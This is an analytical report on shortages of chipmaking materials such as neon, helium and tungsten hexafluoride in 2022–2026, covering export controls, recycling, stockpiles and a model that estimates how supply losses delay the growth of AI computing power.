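Large chipmakers probably face price rises closer to those in the South Korean contracts, but they could afford even the highest spot price. Shi estimates that Samsung will need 920 to 1,000 tonnes in 2026. At 3,000 yuan per kilogram, 1,000 tonnes would cost about $440 million, or roughly half a per cent of its chip division's 2024 sales.

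Chip plants could evidently still get the gas in September, when Liu described memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China as expanding rapidly. They would have been unlikely to expand if they lacked enough gas for their existing lines. Individual plants may have had small losses, as with helium.

### AI memory or scarce tungsten?

Growing demand from memory makers and China's export restrictions on tungsten push up the price of tungsten hexafluoride gas. Most reports list these causes together, but three comparisons help separate their effects.

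Chips use too little tungsten for AI to have caused the shortage of the metal. Tungsten makes up 62% of the weight of tungsten hexafluoride, so the world's 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of the gas contain about 5,000 to 5,500 tonnes of tungsten. Mines produced about 81,000 tonnes of the metal in 2024, so the chip industry uses 6 to 7% of the total. Even if its demand suddenly doubled, the shock to the tungsten market would be modest.

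Companies unconnected to AI also ran short of tungsten. On April 28, Mitsubishi Materials Hardmetal, a Japanese toolmaker, began limiting orders for wear-resistant tools, construction tools and carbide blanks, and told customers that tungsten supply was the reason. Cao and Patel-Campbell (2026), in *Tungsten markets fragmenting as domestic Chinese APT market diverges from exports*, found that prices for a common tungsten compound inside China had diverged from export prices by late June. A worldwide rise in demand should raise both prices together, so the gap suggests that the export controls were the cause.

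Kanto Denka sold more of the finished gas at a higher price in the year to March 2026, which usually means that demand rose. If supply had simply shrunk, the company should have sold less. This evidence covers only one year and one producer, which may also have taken orders from competitors.

The company's forecast for the following year reflects both causes. From the first half of the year to the second, it expected demand to raise sales of specialty gases by ¥6.8 billion, but operating profit on them to fall from ¥4.4 billion to ¥2.6 billion, mainly because of higher tungsten costs.

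The share of the price rise due to each cause is harder to determine. Tungsten powder accounts for 60 to 70% of the cost of making the gas, according to Read. If everything else had stayed the same, the powder would have had to rise to between four and five times its earlier price to explain a 233% increase in the price of the gas. If it rose by less, part of the increase would be due to producers' margins, which grow when demand exceeds the capacity of the gas plants.

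Production capacity for tungsten hexafluoride (WF6) grows slowly because new plants and customer approvals take 18 to 24 months. Demand for the gas doubled in five years, or about 15% a year, according to China.com's *六氟化钨价格大幅攀升* (2026). At that rate, demand would rise by 23 to 32% before new capacity was ready. The industry also had low stocks when the squeeze began, according to Liang's *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (2026). The market might therefore have tightened in 2026 even without the Chinese controls, though probably less abruptly.

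Chinese gas makers gain from both causes. They have cheaper access to the powder and about half of the world's capacity, some 4,500 tonnes a year. The largest, PERIC, already supplies TSMC, Micron and SK hynix and expects to add 1,000 tonnes of capacity to its existing 2,000 in 2027, according to Shi. DIGITIMES reported that PERIC moved to market-based pricing in July. A chipmaker that has already qualified PERIC's gas can switch to it from Japanese gas fairly quickly, but then depends on China for both the gas and the metal.

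Molybdenum will not relieve the shortage soon. Shi estimates that flash memory makers will use about 30 tonnes of it in 2027, less than 0.4% of the tonnage of tungsten hexafluoride. Comparing by weight slightly understates molybdenum's share, because molybdenum is less dense than tungsten and more than a third of the weight of tungsten hexafluoride is fluorine. Thirty tonnes of molybdenum fill the same space as the tungsten from about 90 tonnes of the gas, so the share by volume of metal is nearer 1%.

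### Why hydrofluoric acid became dearer

By July 2026, Formosa Plastics in Taiwan had raised its prices for hydrofluoric acid and the cleaning solvent isopropanol. Zafar (2026), in *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb*, does not give the size of the increase but quotes industry analysts who blamed demand from chip packaging as well as tight supply. Formosa was expected to add capacity in the second half of the year and possibly more in 2027.

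The only available percentage is the 40% rise in Chinese hydrogen fluoride by spring 2026, which Borecraft blamed on dearer sulfuric acid. The chemistry offers a way to check this explanation:

CaF₂ + H₂SO₄ → 2 HF + CaSO₄

Making a tonne of hydrogen fluoride takes about 2.5 tonnes of sulfuric acid, which contain 0.8 tonnes of sulfur. Assuming hydrogen fluoride cost about $1,500 a tonne in January, a 40% rise would add $600, and the price of sulfur would have to rise by about $750 a tonne to explain all of it. That increase would be extraordinary, which suggests that something besides sulfur contributed, such as more expensive fluorspar or higher margins.

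Part of the rise also began before the war. Kanto Denka lists anhydrous hydrogen fluoride among the costs that reduced its profit in the year to March 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz was closed for only the last month of that year. For the following year, the company lists tungsten and lithium compounds, not hydrogen fluoride, as its main cost increases, although its forecast allows for the Middle East crisis.

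AI demand is a more plausible cause of price rises in purified hydrofluoric acid than in fluorspar, its raw material. Chip plants use only a small part of the world's fluorspar, most of which goes into refrigerants, aluminium and steel. But few companies purify the acid to chip grade, so growing orders can strain their plants even while unpurified acid is plentiful. Comparing the prices of the two grades of acid would help show which is scarcer, but the purified grade has no public benchmark price.

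### Glass cloth for chip packaging

The most persistent shortage of 2026 is of the thin glass cloth used in the circuit board under an accelerator. The cloth must expand very little when heated, or the board warps and its joints with the chip can crack. The glass is made from common minerals, but DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) finds that the glass recipe, the drawing of the fibres, the weaving of very thin cloth and customers' approval limit supply and concentrate it in a few companies, such as Japan's Nittobo. Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, reports that orders from the AI boom exceed the capacity of Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, the two largest suppliers. Nittobo plans to spend another ¥20 billion (about $127 million) to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), in *Nittobo's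 T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. The cloth is still short despite this planned growth of nearly 40% a year. Large AI packages need a lot of it, so demand could limit accelerator output without any government action, war or storm.

### How government cuts differ from war and weather

| Disruption | Cause | Warning | Length of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, 2019 | Government | 3 days | About 2 months for gas, 4 for liquid |
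| Gallium and germanium to all countries, 2023 | Government | 4 weeks | A near-stop of weeks; licences still required |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, 2024 | Government | None | 11 months, then suspended |
| Tungsten powder to Japan, 2026 | Government | Little | At least 3 months |
| Neon from Ukraine, 2022 | War | Weeks of military build-up | Supply still limited in 2025 |
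| Helium from Qatar, 2026 | War | Little | 9 months so far |
| Quartz from Spruce Pine, 2024 | Storm | A few days | About 2 weeks or more |
| Nitrogen trifluoride from Shibukawa, 2025 | Fire | None | Possibly months |

Government cuts do not reliably come with more warning than accidents. China gave four weeks' notice in 2023 and none in 2024. But political disputes give buyers an informal warning they can act on. The South Korean court ruling came eight months before Japan's controls, and American and Chinese restrictions had been following each other for years before the ban. Nobody could have foreseen the fire at Shibukawa in this way.

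A government chooses how long to restrict exports, so the length of a restriction is harder to predict than the length of a repair. Sibelco wanted to sell quartz again as soon as it could, but a government may want the shortage to last, or may prefer to keep buyers anxious without cutting them off. China's two-month extension leaves buyers supplied but anxious, whether or not the government intends it. But a government can restore supply immediately because the mines and plants are intact, whereas Qatar needs years to rebuild its damaged LNG trains.

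The causes of shortages differ most in how easily material can be rerouted. A ban on exports to one country does not reduce the world's supply, and traders can profit by moving material through a third country, as they apparently did with antimony. Manufacturers can also move a processing step into the exporting country. When a missile or a flood stops production, buyers can only compete for what remains. Russia's limits on neon and helium were an intermediate case because they applied to many buyers at once but still allowed some exports.

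The exporting government can try to close these routes. China's 2024 ban also forbids companies in other countries from passing the listed materials on to the United States, and in 2025 China began a campaign against smuggling. Chip materials are easier to police than antimony oxide because a chip plant buys from a few approved suppliers and can't accept gas of unknown origin. A targeted ban could therefore hurt chipmakers more than the trade in raw metals suggests, especially if it covered a finished gas such as tungsten hexafluoride and not only tungsten powder.

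Restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them. After 2019, Japanese hydrogen fluoride producers never regained their South Korean sales, and buyers of Chinese gallium and tungsten now have a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. This pressure takes years to have an effect, so it would do little to help a chip plant with three months of gas in storage.

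## Recycling, reduced use and stockpiles

A chip plant can make its stored gas last longer by using less and recovering what leaves its machines. Laser makers have tested both methods on neon, with large savings. Helium recovery is much less advanced, and the best public result comes from a single production line. Many figures companies have announced are targets, which are weaker evidence than the tests.

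### Saving neon with software

A lithography laser needs regular injections of fresh gas because its fluorine runs low and contaminants build up. Gas-saving software adjusts these injections to the laser's condition, which reduces neon use without changing the laser's pulses. In August 2014, the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton announced software that cut neon use by about 50% in its ArF immersion lasers, which are used in machines that print through a film of water. Most of the rise in neon prices came later, so high prices probably contributed more to the software's adoption than to its development.

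In 2015 Gigaphoton offered the software free, with conditions, to owners of more of its lasers. Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton launches "Neon Gas Rescue Program" to address shortage* reports savings of 25% for KrF and ordinary ArF lasers and up to 50% for immersion lasers. The company also promised to cut the time needed to test a new gas supplier from 6–12 months to as little as one month. That could help a plant that was running out more than a 25% saving would, although a cautious chipmaker might still insist on its own tests.

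The JRC puts the savings that laser makers achieved after 2015 at 25 to 70%. Software alone probably did not reach the upper figure, because the range also covers systems that collect, clean and reinject used gas. If software cuts gas use by a share s, and recycling returns a share r of what is left, the neon that a plant still has to buy is

(1 − s) × (1 − r)

of the original amount. Halving the gas use and recycling 40% of the rest, for example, gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, a saving of 70%.

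The market as a whole saved less than this, about 20% by early 2016 according to an estimate in gasworld, which suggests that many lasers were still running without the upgrades. Chipmakers that had installed the software before 2022 already needed less neon, which helped their stocks last, but they could not halve their use again when the Ukrainian purifiers closed.

### Cleaning and reusing neon

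Laser exhaust is well suited to recycling because more than 95% of it is unreacted neon. A scrubber first removes the fluorine, which would corrode downstream equipment. A purifier then removes traces of air and the compounds that fluorine formed inside the laser. This leaves neon, perhaps with a little argon, krypton or xenon. The operator restores the right proportions and returns the gas to the laser with fresh fluorine.

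Gigaphoton's system recycles neon beside the lasers (Gigaphoton, 2016). One unit connects directly to the gas lines of up to five lasers without interrupting them. SK hynix instead collects the scrubbed gas in a tank, and the Korean gas company TEMC separates out the neon, purifies it and supplies it back to the plant. Transport adds time and some losses, but TEMC can check the recycled neon as it would check new gas.

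Recycling neon can let impurities build up, and the problem grows as more of the gas is reused. Suppose the purifier doesn't remove a certain impurity at all, and each pass through the laser adds the same small amount of it. If a share r of the gas returns each time, the impurity eventually reaches 1/(1 − r) times the level a single pass would leave. That is nearly four times as much at a recycling rate of 73%, and more than twelve times at 92%. A chipmaker therefore can't assume that recycled neon will behave like new neon, even if the first batches do.

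The laser maker Cymer has certified gas from a recycling system made by the American supplier EFC as compatible with its lasers, according to the American Chemistry Council's *EFC’s Innovative Neon Gas Recycling System Advances Sustainability in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. The council is a trade association promoting the product, and certification doesn't show how many plants use the system.

The table separates what companies have measured from what they have planned.

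| Method | Where | Gas saved or recycled | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | KrF and ordinary ArF lasers | 25% | Offered from late 2015 |
| Software | ArF immersion lasers | Up to 50% | Announced in 2014 |
| Gigaphoton recycler | Five KrF lasers at a chip plant | 85% | Field test |
| Gigaphoton recycler | One ArF laser at the company | 92% | In-house test |
| SK hynix and TEMC | Number of lasers unknown | 72.7% | Reported in April 2024 |
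| SK hynix and TEMC | As above | 77% | Planned |
| Samsung | All lithography lasers | 75% of neon needs | Planned from 2025 |

In 2015, Gigaphoton expected to recycle up to 50% of the gas. Its tests did better than that, and the lasers stayed stable. But the tests covered only six lasers, and a large plant has many more.

### Did Samsung and SK hynix reach their targets?

In March 2024, KED Global cited unnamed industry sources as saying that Samsung aimed to meet 75% of its neon needs for lithography with recycled gas from 2025. They said Samsung had already made chips with recycled neon without any loss of quality. A Korean partner was to purify the gas.

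It is unclear whether Samsung reached that goal. In its sustainability report, Samsung (2026) describes how its chip division recycles materials and gives helium as the example of a gas it recovers, but that section does not mention neon. The omission is only weak evidence of failure, because a company can have many reasons for leaving something out of such a report. Still, getting three quarters of its lasers' gas from recycling would have been more worth reporting than the recycled phone keys that Samsung did include.

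The target was demanding because recycled gas can't cover a larger share of a plant's needs than the plant recovers. At the 85% recovery rate Gigaphoton measured on connected lasers, Samsung would have had to connect lasers accounting for about 88% of its neon use to meet the target.

SK hynix reported its 72.7% recovery rate less than four weeks after the Samsung story. Both projects were described as an industry first, although Gigaphoton had taken its recycler to a customer's plant eight years earlier. SK hynix calculates the rate by multiplying figures for emissions, capture and purification yield, which it did not publish separately. Losses of 10% at each step would be enough to explain the result, since three steps at 90% give 73%. SK hynix plans to reach its target of 77% by improving the purification yield, and in this example raising that yield to 95% would be enough.

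There is no clear sign that SK hynix has reached 77%, or that recycled neon now supplies its plants in large quantities. The company divides the development of recycling methods into five stages. Its goal for 2025 was to bring ten materials, including neon, helium, hydrogen and sulfuric acid, to the third stage, "material evaluation". Even if it met that goal on time, some of the ten could still have been far from routine use.

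In a third Korean project, the gas supplier SK materials airplus agreed in December 2022 to work with the American company Arencibia to recover rare gases from industrial exhaust, according to Aju Daily. The agreement shows interest in recycling but does not show that any recycled gas was being supplied.

### Why helium is harder to recover

Neon leaves the plant's lasers in one fairly pure stream, while helium escapes from etching machines, deposition chambers and leak tests all over the building, and much of it mixes with other gases. Helium that leaks from behind a wafer, for instance, enters the etching chamber and leaves with corrosive waste through the vacuum pumps, where operators often add nitrogen to make the waste safer.

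The helium can be heavily diluted. If a machine leaks 20 cubic centimetres of helium a minute and the pumps add 40 litres of nitrogen in the same time, the exhaust is only 0.05% helium. These flows are illustrative, but that concentration is near the bottom of the range found in natural gas. A gas producer can recover helium at such a low concentration because it liquefies the natural gas anyway, but a chip plant would have to collect and separate all that nitrogen just to get the helium.

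Samsung sensibly started with the cleaner streams. Its system captures what the company calls high-purity exhaust helium, which would otherwise be vented, then purifies it and returns it to the plant. By 2025 Samsung had installed the system on one production line, where it saved about 4.7 tonnes of helium a year.

That is about 26,000 cubic metres of gas, a useful amount for one line. The chip industry uses roughly 42 million cubic metres a year, so it would take about 160 such installations to cut its demand by a tenth. Samsung doesn't give the line's total helium use, so outsiders can't calculate a recovery rate. The other Korean projects don't provide a measured rate for helium either. Samsung says it wants to extend recycling to more materials with supply risks, but it gives no date or volume.

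Recycling is easier for users of liquid helium. The magnet of an MRI scanner sits in a closed vessel, so the helium that boils off is nearly pure. Sophia Hayes, the chemist who spoke to Marketplace, said that engineers can adapt these instruments to recycle their helium. In a shortage, this could also help chipmakers, because hospitals and laboratories that recycle helium leave more for other buyers.

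Price also affects which gases companies recycle. According to the JRC, xenon users have long returned dirty gas for purification because xenon is expensive, but there was little interest in recycling krypton, which was cheap and plentiful. Helium's price falls between shortages, which lowers the return on a recovery system. Even if helium returned to a high price of about $71 per cubic metre, Samsung's 4.7 tonnes would be worth less than $2 million a year.

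### Keeping neon and helium in store

Pure neon keeps almost indefinitely in a steel cylinder, but the finished laser mixture keeps less well because its fluorine slowly reacts with the metal. Neon also takes little space to store. A 47-litre cylinder filled to 150 times atmospheric pressure holds about 6 kg. South Korea's chip industry uses about 31 tonnes in three months, which would fit into about 5,000 cylinders.

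Liquid helium is much harder to store because it takes very little heat to evaporate. One watt of heat leaking into the container boils off about 1.4 litres an hour. With an assumed leak of 5 watts, a container holding 40,000 litres would turn about 12% of its liquid into gas in a month. How much of that gas escapes depends on the container, but a chipmaker can't stockpile liquid helium and leave it for a year.

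Compressed helium doesn't boil away, but chip plants need a lot of it. The industry uses about 70 times as much helium as neon, by volume of gas. Large underground stores can hold enough, but they belong to gas companies and are mostly far from the plants in Taiwan and South Korea.

Samsung and SK hynix said in March 2026 that they had enough helium for several months of disruption, according to The Star's *Middle East tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks* (2026). The newspaper also carried a warning that such materials can't be stockpiled indefinitely. It is unclear how much of this helium was at the plants and how much was in suppliers' tanks or still at sea. Helium already in transit when a disruption begins helps cover the shortage, but there may not be as much on the way when the next one starts.

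Estimates of neon stocks in 2022 ranged from one to twelve months of supply. The JRC took them from press reports, not from a survey, and some may have included gas held by suppliers.

Helium stocks would have covered only part of what the 2026 war put at risk. South Korea's industry ministry counted 14 other items in the chip supply chain, including bromine and inspection equipment, for which the country depends heavily on the Middle East, according to Evertiq's *South Korea flags risk to semiconductor materials amid Iran conflict* (2026). South Korea could get many of them at home or from other countries.

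### Public helium reserves

The United States used to keep a national helium stockpile in Texas. Congress ordered its privatisation in 2013, and the gas company Messer finished buying the federal helium system in 2024, according to St. John. Marketplace attributes the privatisation to lawmakers who wanted to cut government spending. Qatar stopped exporting helium less than two years after the sale was completed.

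It is hard to establish whether the sale left chipmakers exposed in 2026. The sale did not destroy the underground store, and a private owner also has a good reason to sell helium when it is scarce and expensive. But the government lost the ability to choose when to sell the helium and to whom. It could have saved helium for an emergency when a company would have sold it, or put hospitals and chip plants ahead of higher bidders. Even then, the reserve's crude helium would have had to pass through refineries with limited capacity.

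China, by contrast, was taking steps to build a helium reserve, DIGITIMES reported in June 2026. Li reported in August that chip plants, space launches and medical imaging were all raising the country's demand. The reserve can't protect anyone yet because it is still being built, and its size is unclear. Filling it during a shortage could make matters worse for other buyers, since China imports most of its helium and would compete with them for the same containers.

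### Why new supply comes late

Investors in spare capacity face the same timing problem that held back new rare-gas units at European steelworks. For example, the neon plant at POSCO's steelworks in South Korea can make about 20 tonnes a year. At South Korea's average import prices, that output would have been worth about $1 million in 2021, $32 million in 2022 and $3 million in 2023.

POSCO was lucky to start in January 2022. A company that decided to build in March 2022 and took one to three years would have opened between March 2023 and March 2025, when most of the extra profit had gone. If everyone expects the price to fall back, few companies build, and the next shortage begins with too little capacity.

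The American market for excimer laser gas is also small, with sales of about $40 million a year according to DeCarlo and Goodman. Linde's plant in Texas, which presumably makes other gases too, cost $250 million, more than six years of those sales. DeCarlo and Goodman add that neon is so scarce that few sites can support a purification plant.

Some reports of new supply also need checking. SPIE's *Supplying Noble Gases for Photonics in War Time* describes a "neon-rich area" off Brazil where Karoon Energy was drilling a second well. The area appears to be an oil field that the company named Neon, and commercial neon comes only from air.

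A customer's commitment can make a plant less risky. SK hynix wanted a domestic source, and POSCO and TEMC kept the cost down by using existing facilities instead of building a new air separation unit. SK hynix tested the gas and in return receives it as a top priority. Helium producers need such arrangements less while prices are high. Marketplace reports that Blue Spruce Operating plans a helium and natural gas plant in Wyoming, which already supplies about 20% of the world's helium. If Qatari exports recover before the plant opens, it will have to sell into a weaker market.

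The same timing problem affects recycling. SK hynix expected its neon project to save 40 billion won ($30 million) a year at one future plant, based on the 2022 price of neon. If the company used the average import price, the project would save 18 to 19 tonnes of neon a year, worth about $3 million at the 2023 price. SK hynix may continue such work anyway to meet its environmental targets, which call for recycled materials to make up more than 30% of the materials it uses by 2030.

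### Do chipmakers hold enough?

Neon is cheap enough to stockpile even against rare shortages. Three months' supply for all of South Korea would have cost about $5 million at the 2023 price. If finance and storage cost 10% a year, holding it would cost about $500,000 a year. If a shortage without this stock would cost the country 1% of one month's chip exports, or about $100 million, the stock would pay for itself as long as such shortages came more often than once in 200 years.

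Buying the same gas in a panic, at the peak price of June 2022, would have cost about $90 million, and the gas would have lost most of that value within a year. Stocking up in quiet times costs very little, but companies that wait for a crisis have a good reason to buy less than they need, because the price may soon fall.

Private stocks might be too small for other reasons. A chipmaker weighs its own lost sales but not its customers' losses, which could be large for AI hardware because a missing processor can leave memory, servers and a data centre building unused. Managers may also count on the government or their gas supplier to give them priority. And while stockpiling neon is cheap, stockpiling helium may not be, because the volumes are much greater and some of the gas is lost in storage.

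However, large chipmakers that relied on private stocks kept their plants running through both the neon shortage of 2022 and the helium shortage of 2026. If companies already store enough gas to get through a shortage, a public reserve might mostly replace gas they would have bought anyway, because they could hold less once the government held more.

Large chipmakers have coped with shortages so far, but this doesn't show that their stocks alone were sufficient, because they could also buy Chinese neon in 2022 and American helium in 2026. They would have to rely much more on their stocks if a disruption cut off those alternatives too. Small companies are more vulnerable even in a milder shortage, since they tend to hold less gas and have less influence over suppliers. A public reserve could help them, but only if it held gas that their plants had already approved or could approve before their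 own tanks were empty.

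## Estimating the effect on AI computing power

No chipmaker has reported making fewer AI accelerators because of a gas shortage, so any figure for the effect on AI computing power has to be calculated. A shortage can do harm by raising the price of a material or by leaving chip plants without enough of it. The higher price matters very little. The harm from missing supply depends on which other users can give up the material, how much the plants have stored and how long the shortage lasts.

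### What a price spike adds to a wafer

Chip production used about 540 tonnes of neon in 2021, by the Techcet estimate that TechCentral carried. SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Set New Records in 2021* (2022) puts that year's shipments at 14,165 million square inches of silicon. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 109.6 square inches, so the total equals about 129 million wafers of that size, and

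540 million grams / 129 million wafers ≈ 4.2 grams per wafer

South Korea paid an average of $2.28 million a tonne for Chinese neon in the second quarter of 2022, according to ETNews. At that price, the neon for an average wafer cost about $9.50, up from about 24 cents in 2021. At the June peak, it cost $12.

TrendForce relayed reports that TSMC's 3 nm wafers sell for between $20,000 and $27,000 each, and its 2 nm wafers for about $30,000. For a 3 nm wafer priced at $25,000, neon costing $12 would be about 0.05% of the price.

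The average neon use per wafer understates what an advanced wafer needs, because it includes wafers for simple chips that need far fewer exposures. On the generous assumption that an advanced wafer uses ten times the average, its neon would have cost about $120 in June 2022, or 0.5% of the wafer's price.

The same method works for other materials. The table shows each material's yearly use divided by the 129 million wafers of 2021. The helium and tungsten figures are from later years, when plants probably processed more silicon, so their true amounts per wafer may be lower.

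| Material | Yearly use in chips | Per average wafer | High price | Cost per average wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 540 tonnes | 4.2 g | $2.90 per g (June 2022) | $12 |
| Helium | 42 million cubic metres | 0.33 cubic metres | $71 per cubic metre (feared in 2026) | $23 |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | 8,000–9,000 tonnes | 62–70 g | About $0.26 per g (June 2026) | $17 |

If all three prices peaked at once and an advanced wafer needed ten times the average amount of each material, the materials would cost about $520, or 2% of the price of a $25,000 wafer. TSMC was reportedly planning to raise its prices for 3 to 7 nm wafers by single-digit percentages in 2026 anyway. A 5% increase would add $1,250 to the price of the same wafer.

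The buyer of an accelerator would hardly notice this cost. If a wafer yields 50 working processors, the $520 comes to about $10 per processor. In a 2024 study of the limits to AI growth, the research group Epoch AI put the price of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, at about $30,000. The memory stacks would add some gas costs, but not enough to make a noticeable difference to the buyer.

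### Missing material costs more than expensive material

A gas shortage can halt production even if the gas adds little to the cost of each wafer. If an advanced wafer needs 42 grams of neon, each missing gram delays about $600 worth of wafers, roughly 200 times the price of a gram at the 2022 peak.

The US Geological Survey found a similar gap when it modelled a Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) simulates a year in which China exports neither metal, using an early version of the model behind the 2025 US list of critical minerals. The model calculates how 405 American industries could keep their output as close as possible to normal using only the remaining metal.

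| | Gallium | Germanium | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in supply outside China | 39.5% | 5.5% | – |
| New price as a multiple of the old one | Over 2.5 | 1.26 | – |
| Loss of US GDP | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Range of the estimate | $1.7–8.2 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |
| Share of the loss due to higher prices | 6.1% | 2.2% | – |

Nearly all of the loss comes from products that companies can't make, because the devices are worth far more than the metal in them. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues warn that this may not be true of every material, but it should be true of neon and helium, which cost very little compared with a wafer.

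The model's price forecasts are less reliable. It predicted that a complete cutoff of Chinese exports would raise the price of germanium by only 26%, but the price rose nearly fivefold between the start of 2023 and September 2025, even though China kept licensing some exports. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model covers a single year with constant demand and assumes that companies would release their stocks. Companies holding germanium may have preferred to keep it as restrictions tightened.

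The semiconductor industry bears 46.5% of the gallium loss. But the estimate covers many devices besides AI chips and leaves out accelerators that plants abroad could no longer make. The survey's 2025 model, by Nassar and colleagues, has the same limitations.

### Can one missing input stop a whole plant?

People who worry about chip materials often argue that losing a single cheap gas could shut down a plant, because the plant needs every one of its inputs. This is true when the loss is complete, since without neon, lithography lasers stop within hours and no wafer can get past its next exposure.

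But most shortages are partial. Economists describe a production process without substitutes by a simple rule:

output = the smallest of (supply of an input / amount needed per unit), taken over all inputs

By this rule, a plant that loses 10% of its neon loses 10% of its output, because it can switch off a tenth of its lasers and run the rest normally. The loss would be slightly larger if the idle lasers stayed ready for use. Lasers in the 1990s, for example, used a tenth as much gas when idle as when firing continuously. If every laser kept using at least that much, a 10% cut in gas would reduce output by 11%.

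This effect is still far larger than an estimate based on neon's cost. A common shortcut for small shocks multiplies the missing share of an input by the input's share of total cost. If a tenth of the neon is missing and neon makes up 0.05% of the wafer's price, the shortcut gives a loss of 0.005%. If nothing can replace the gas, the loss would be 10%, about 2,000 times larger.

The rule also means that losses from simultaneous shortages are not added together. If neon and helium are each 10% short, output falls by 10%, not 20%, because the wafers that can't be made for lack of neon don't need helium either.

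A plant with hundreds of inputs faces supply disruptions more often than a plant with only a few. Suppose 50 of its materials are hard to replace and each has a 1% chance of a serious disruption in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disruption is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. In practice, disruptions tend to occur together. The war in the Middle East affected both helium and sulfur and put bromine at risk. Bateman (2026), an analyst at the research firm Omdia, reports that Israel provides 97% of South Korea's bromine imports.

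Accelerator production as a whole works much like a single plant. Epoch AI notes that it "scales only as fast as the slowest link", so a shortage in that link is especially harmful, while a small shortage elsewhere may do no harm. If the industry can make processors for 120 accelerators but package only 100, a gas shortage that cuts processor output by a tenth still leaves enough processors for 108, and the industry still ships 100. If the shortage instead cuts packaging by a tenth, the industry ships 90.

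### How much gas is left for chip plants

Chipmakers can outbid most other users of a gas, so the loss to chips may be smaller than the loss to the world. Let c be the share of the gas that chip plants normally use and s the share of supply that disappears. If chip plants come first, everyone else has to cut their use by

s / (1 − c)

This works until the other users have nothing left to give up, which happens when s reaches 1 − c. Beyond that point, even with complete priority, chip plants are short by

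1 − (1 − s)/c

The JRC estimates that lithography accounts for about three quarters of world neon demand, so cutting off all other users would make up for a supply loss of at most about 25%. If supply fell by half, lithography would be about a third short of what it needs, even if it received all the remaining neon.

The world probably lost less than half of its neon supply in 2022. The jump in South Korean import prices suggested a shortfall of 24 to 30%. Users other than lithography could have absorbed a 24% shortfall, but only just. A 30% shortfall would have left lithography about 7% short, which stocks could easily make up. These results depend heavily on the assumption that lithography uses three-quarters of the world's neon. If it used only half, the other users could absorb a 50% loss.

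Helium is more forgiving. If 30% of supply disappears and chips use a quarter, other users have to cut by 40% and chip plants can have all they need. The quarter comes from a single supply-chain specialist at Moody's, and there is no good statistical source for it. Fortunately, the answer changes only moderately with the share:

| Chips' share of helium use | Cut by other users if 30% is lost | Largest loss other users can absorb |
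|---|---|---|
| 15% | 35% | 85% |
| 25% | 40% | 75% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% |

If chipmaking accounts for a quarter of helium use and other producers replace enough Qatari helium to bring the shortfall down to 10%, other users need to cut their use by only 13% to keep chipmakers fully supplied. That fits what happened in 2026, when laboratories went without helium and large chip plants kept running.

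These are best cases for chipmakers because they assume that gas can go wherever it is worth most. Purity, distance and contracts often prevent this. Bateman wrote that plants in Taiwan and South Korea were rationing helium and that this could reduce chip production. Rationing inside a plant may only reduce less important uses, such as purging.

### How long stocks last

A plant that is short of gas can keep working at full speed until its stock is gone. Suppose it starts with enough for B months of normal use. Each month it receives a fraction 1 − s of its normal supply, where s is now the plant's own shortfall. If it saves a fraction k of its normal use without making fewer chips, it uses 1 − k. The difference, s − k, comes out of storage, so the stock lasts

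B / (s − k) months

If a chipmaker has three months of stock, loses 50% of its gas supply and cuts its use by 25%, it draws down a quarter of a month's normal use each month, so the stock lasts 3/0.25 = 12 months. If the savings are at least as large as the shortfall, the stock never runs out. Korean chipmakers usually held more than three months' worth of neon in 2022, according to ETNews.

Savings make the stock last much longer because they are subtracted from the shortfall. Without them, the same stock would last 6 months instead of 12. A 25% saving is optimistic for a plant that already has gas-saving software. At 10%, the stock would last 7.5 months.

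Whether this is enough depends on how long it takes to bring in a new source. Approving a new supplier of laser gas takes 3 to 18 months. To get through 18 months with a 50% shortfall and 25% savings, a plant would need 18 × 0.25 = 4.5 months of stock. With savings of only 10%, it would need 7.2 months.

The plant doesn't have to close when the stock runs out. From then on, its output falls by

(s − k) / (1 − k)

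because it has less gas but also needs less for each wafer. With a 50% shortfall and 25% savings, the loss is a third.

Even then, a cut in output at a processor plant would take roughly four months to reduce deliveries of accelerators to AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and package it about 8 weeks before.

### From lost output to a delay in computing power

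The total computing power of installed AI chips grows so fast that it makes sense to express a loss as a delay. If a shortage causes the world to reach some level in July instead of June, the delay is one month.

Assume that output grows steadily at a continuous annual rate g. If it grows 2.5 times a year, g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or 0.92. Assume also that old chips stay in use, so installed computing power is the sum of everything made so far and grows at the same rate. Of the total installed at any moment, a fraction 1 − e^(−gτ) then dates from the last τ years. If a shortage removes a fraction q of output during those years, the installed total at the end is lower by

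q × (1 − e^(−gτ))

To turn this into time, one asks how long ago the undisturbed total was that low. The answer is

delay = −ln[1 − q(1 − e^(−gτ))] / g

With growth of 2.3 times a year and a 10% loss of production for six months, the delay is about 15 days. If all production stops (q = 1), the formula gives a delay equal to the length of the stoppage, as expected.

The current growth rate is slightly higher. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and a separate estimate on the same page puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in the latest year. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since, but it isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that total installed computing power has grown 3.3 times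 a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

The table uses growth of 2.5 times a year. The losses are illustrative and apply to accelerator output, not gas supply.

| Output lost | Duration | Installed computing power missing at the end | Delay at the end | Delay a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 months | 1.5% | 6 days | 2 days |
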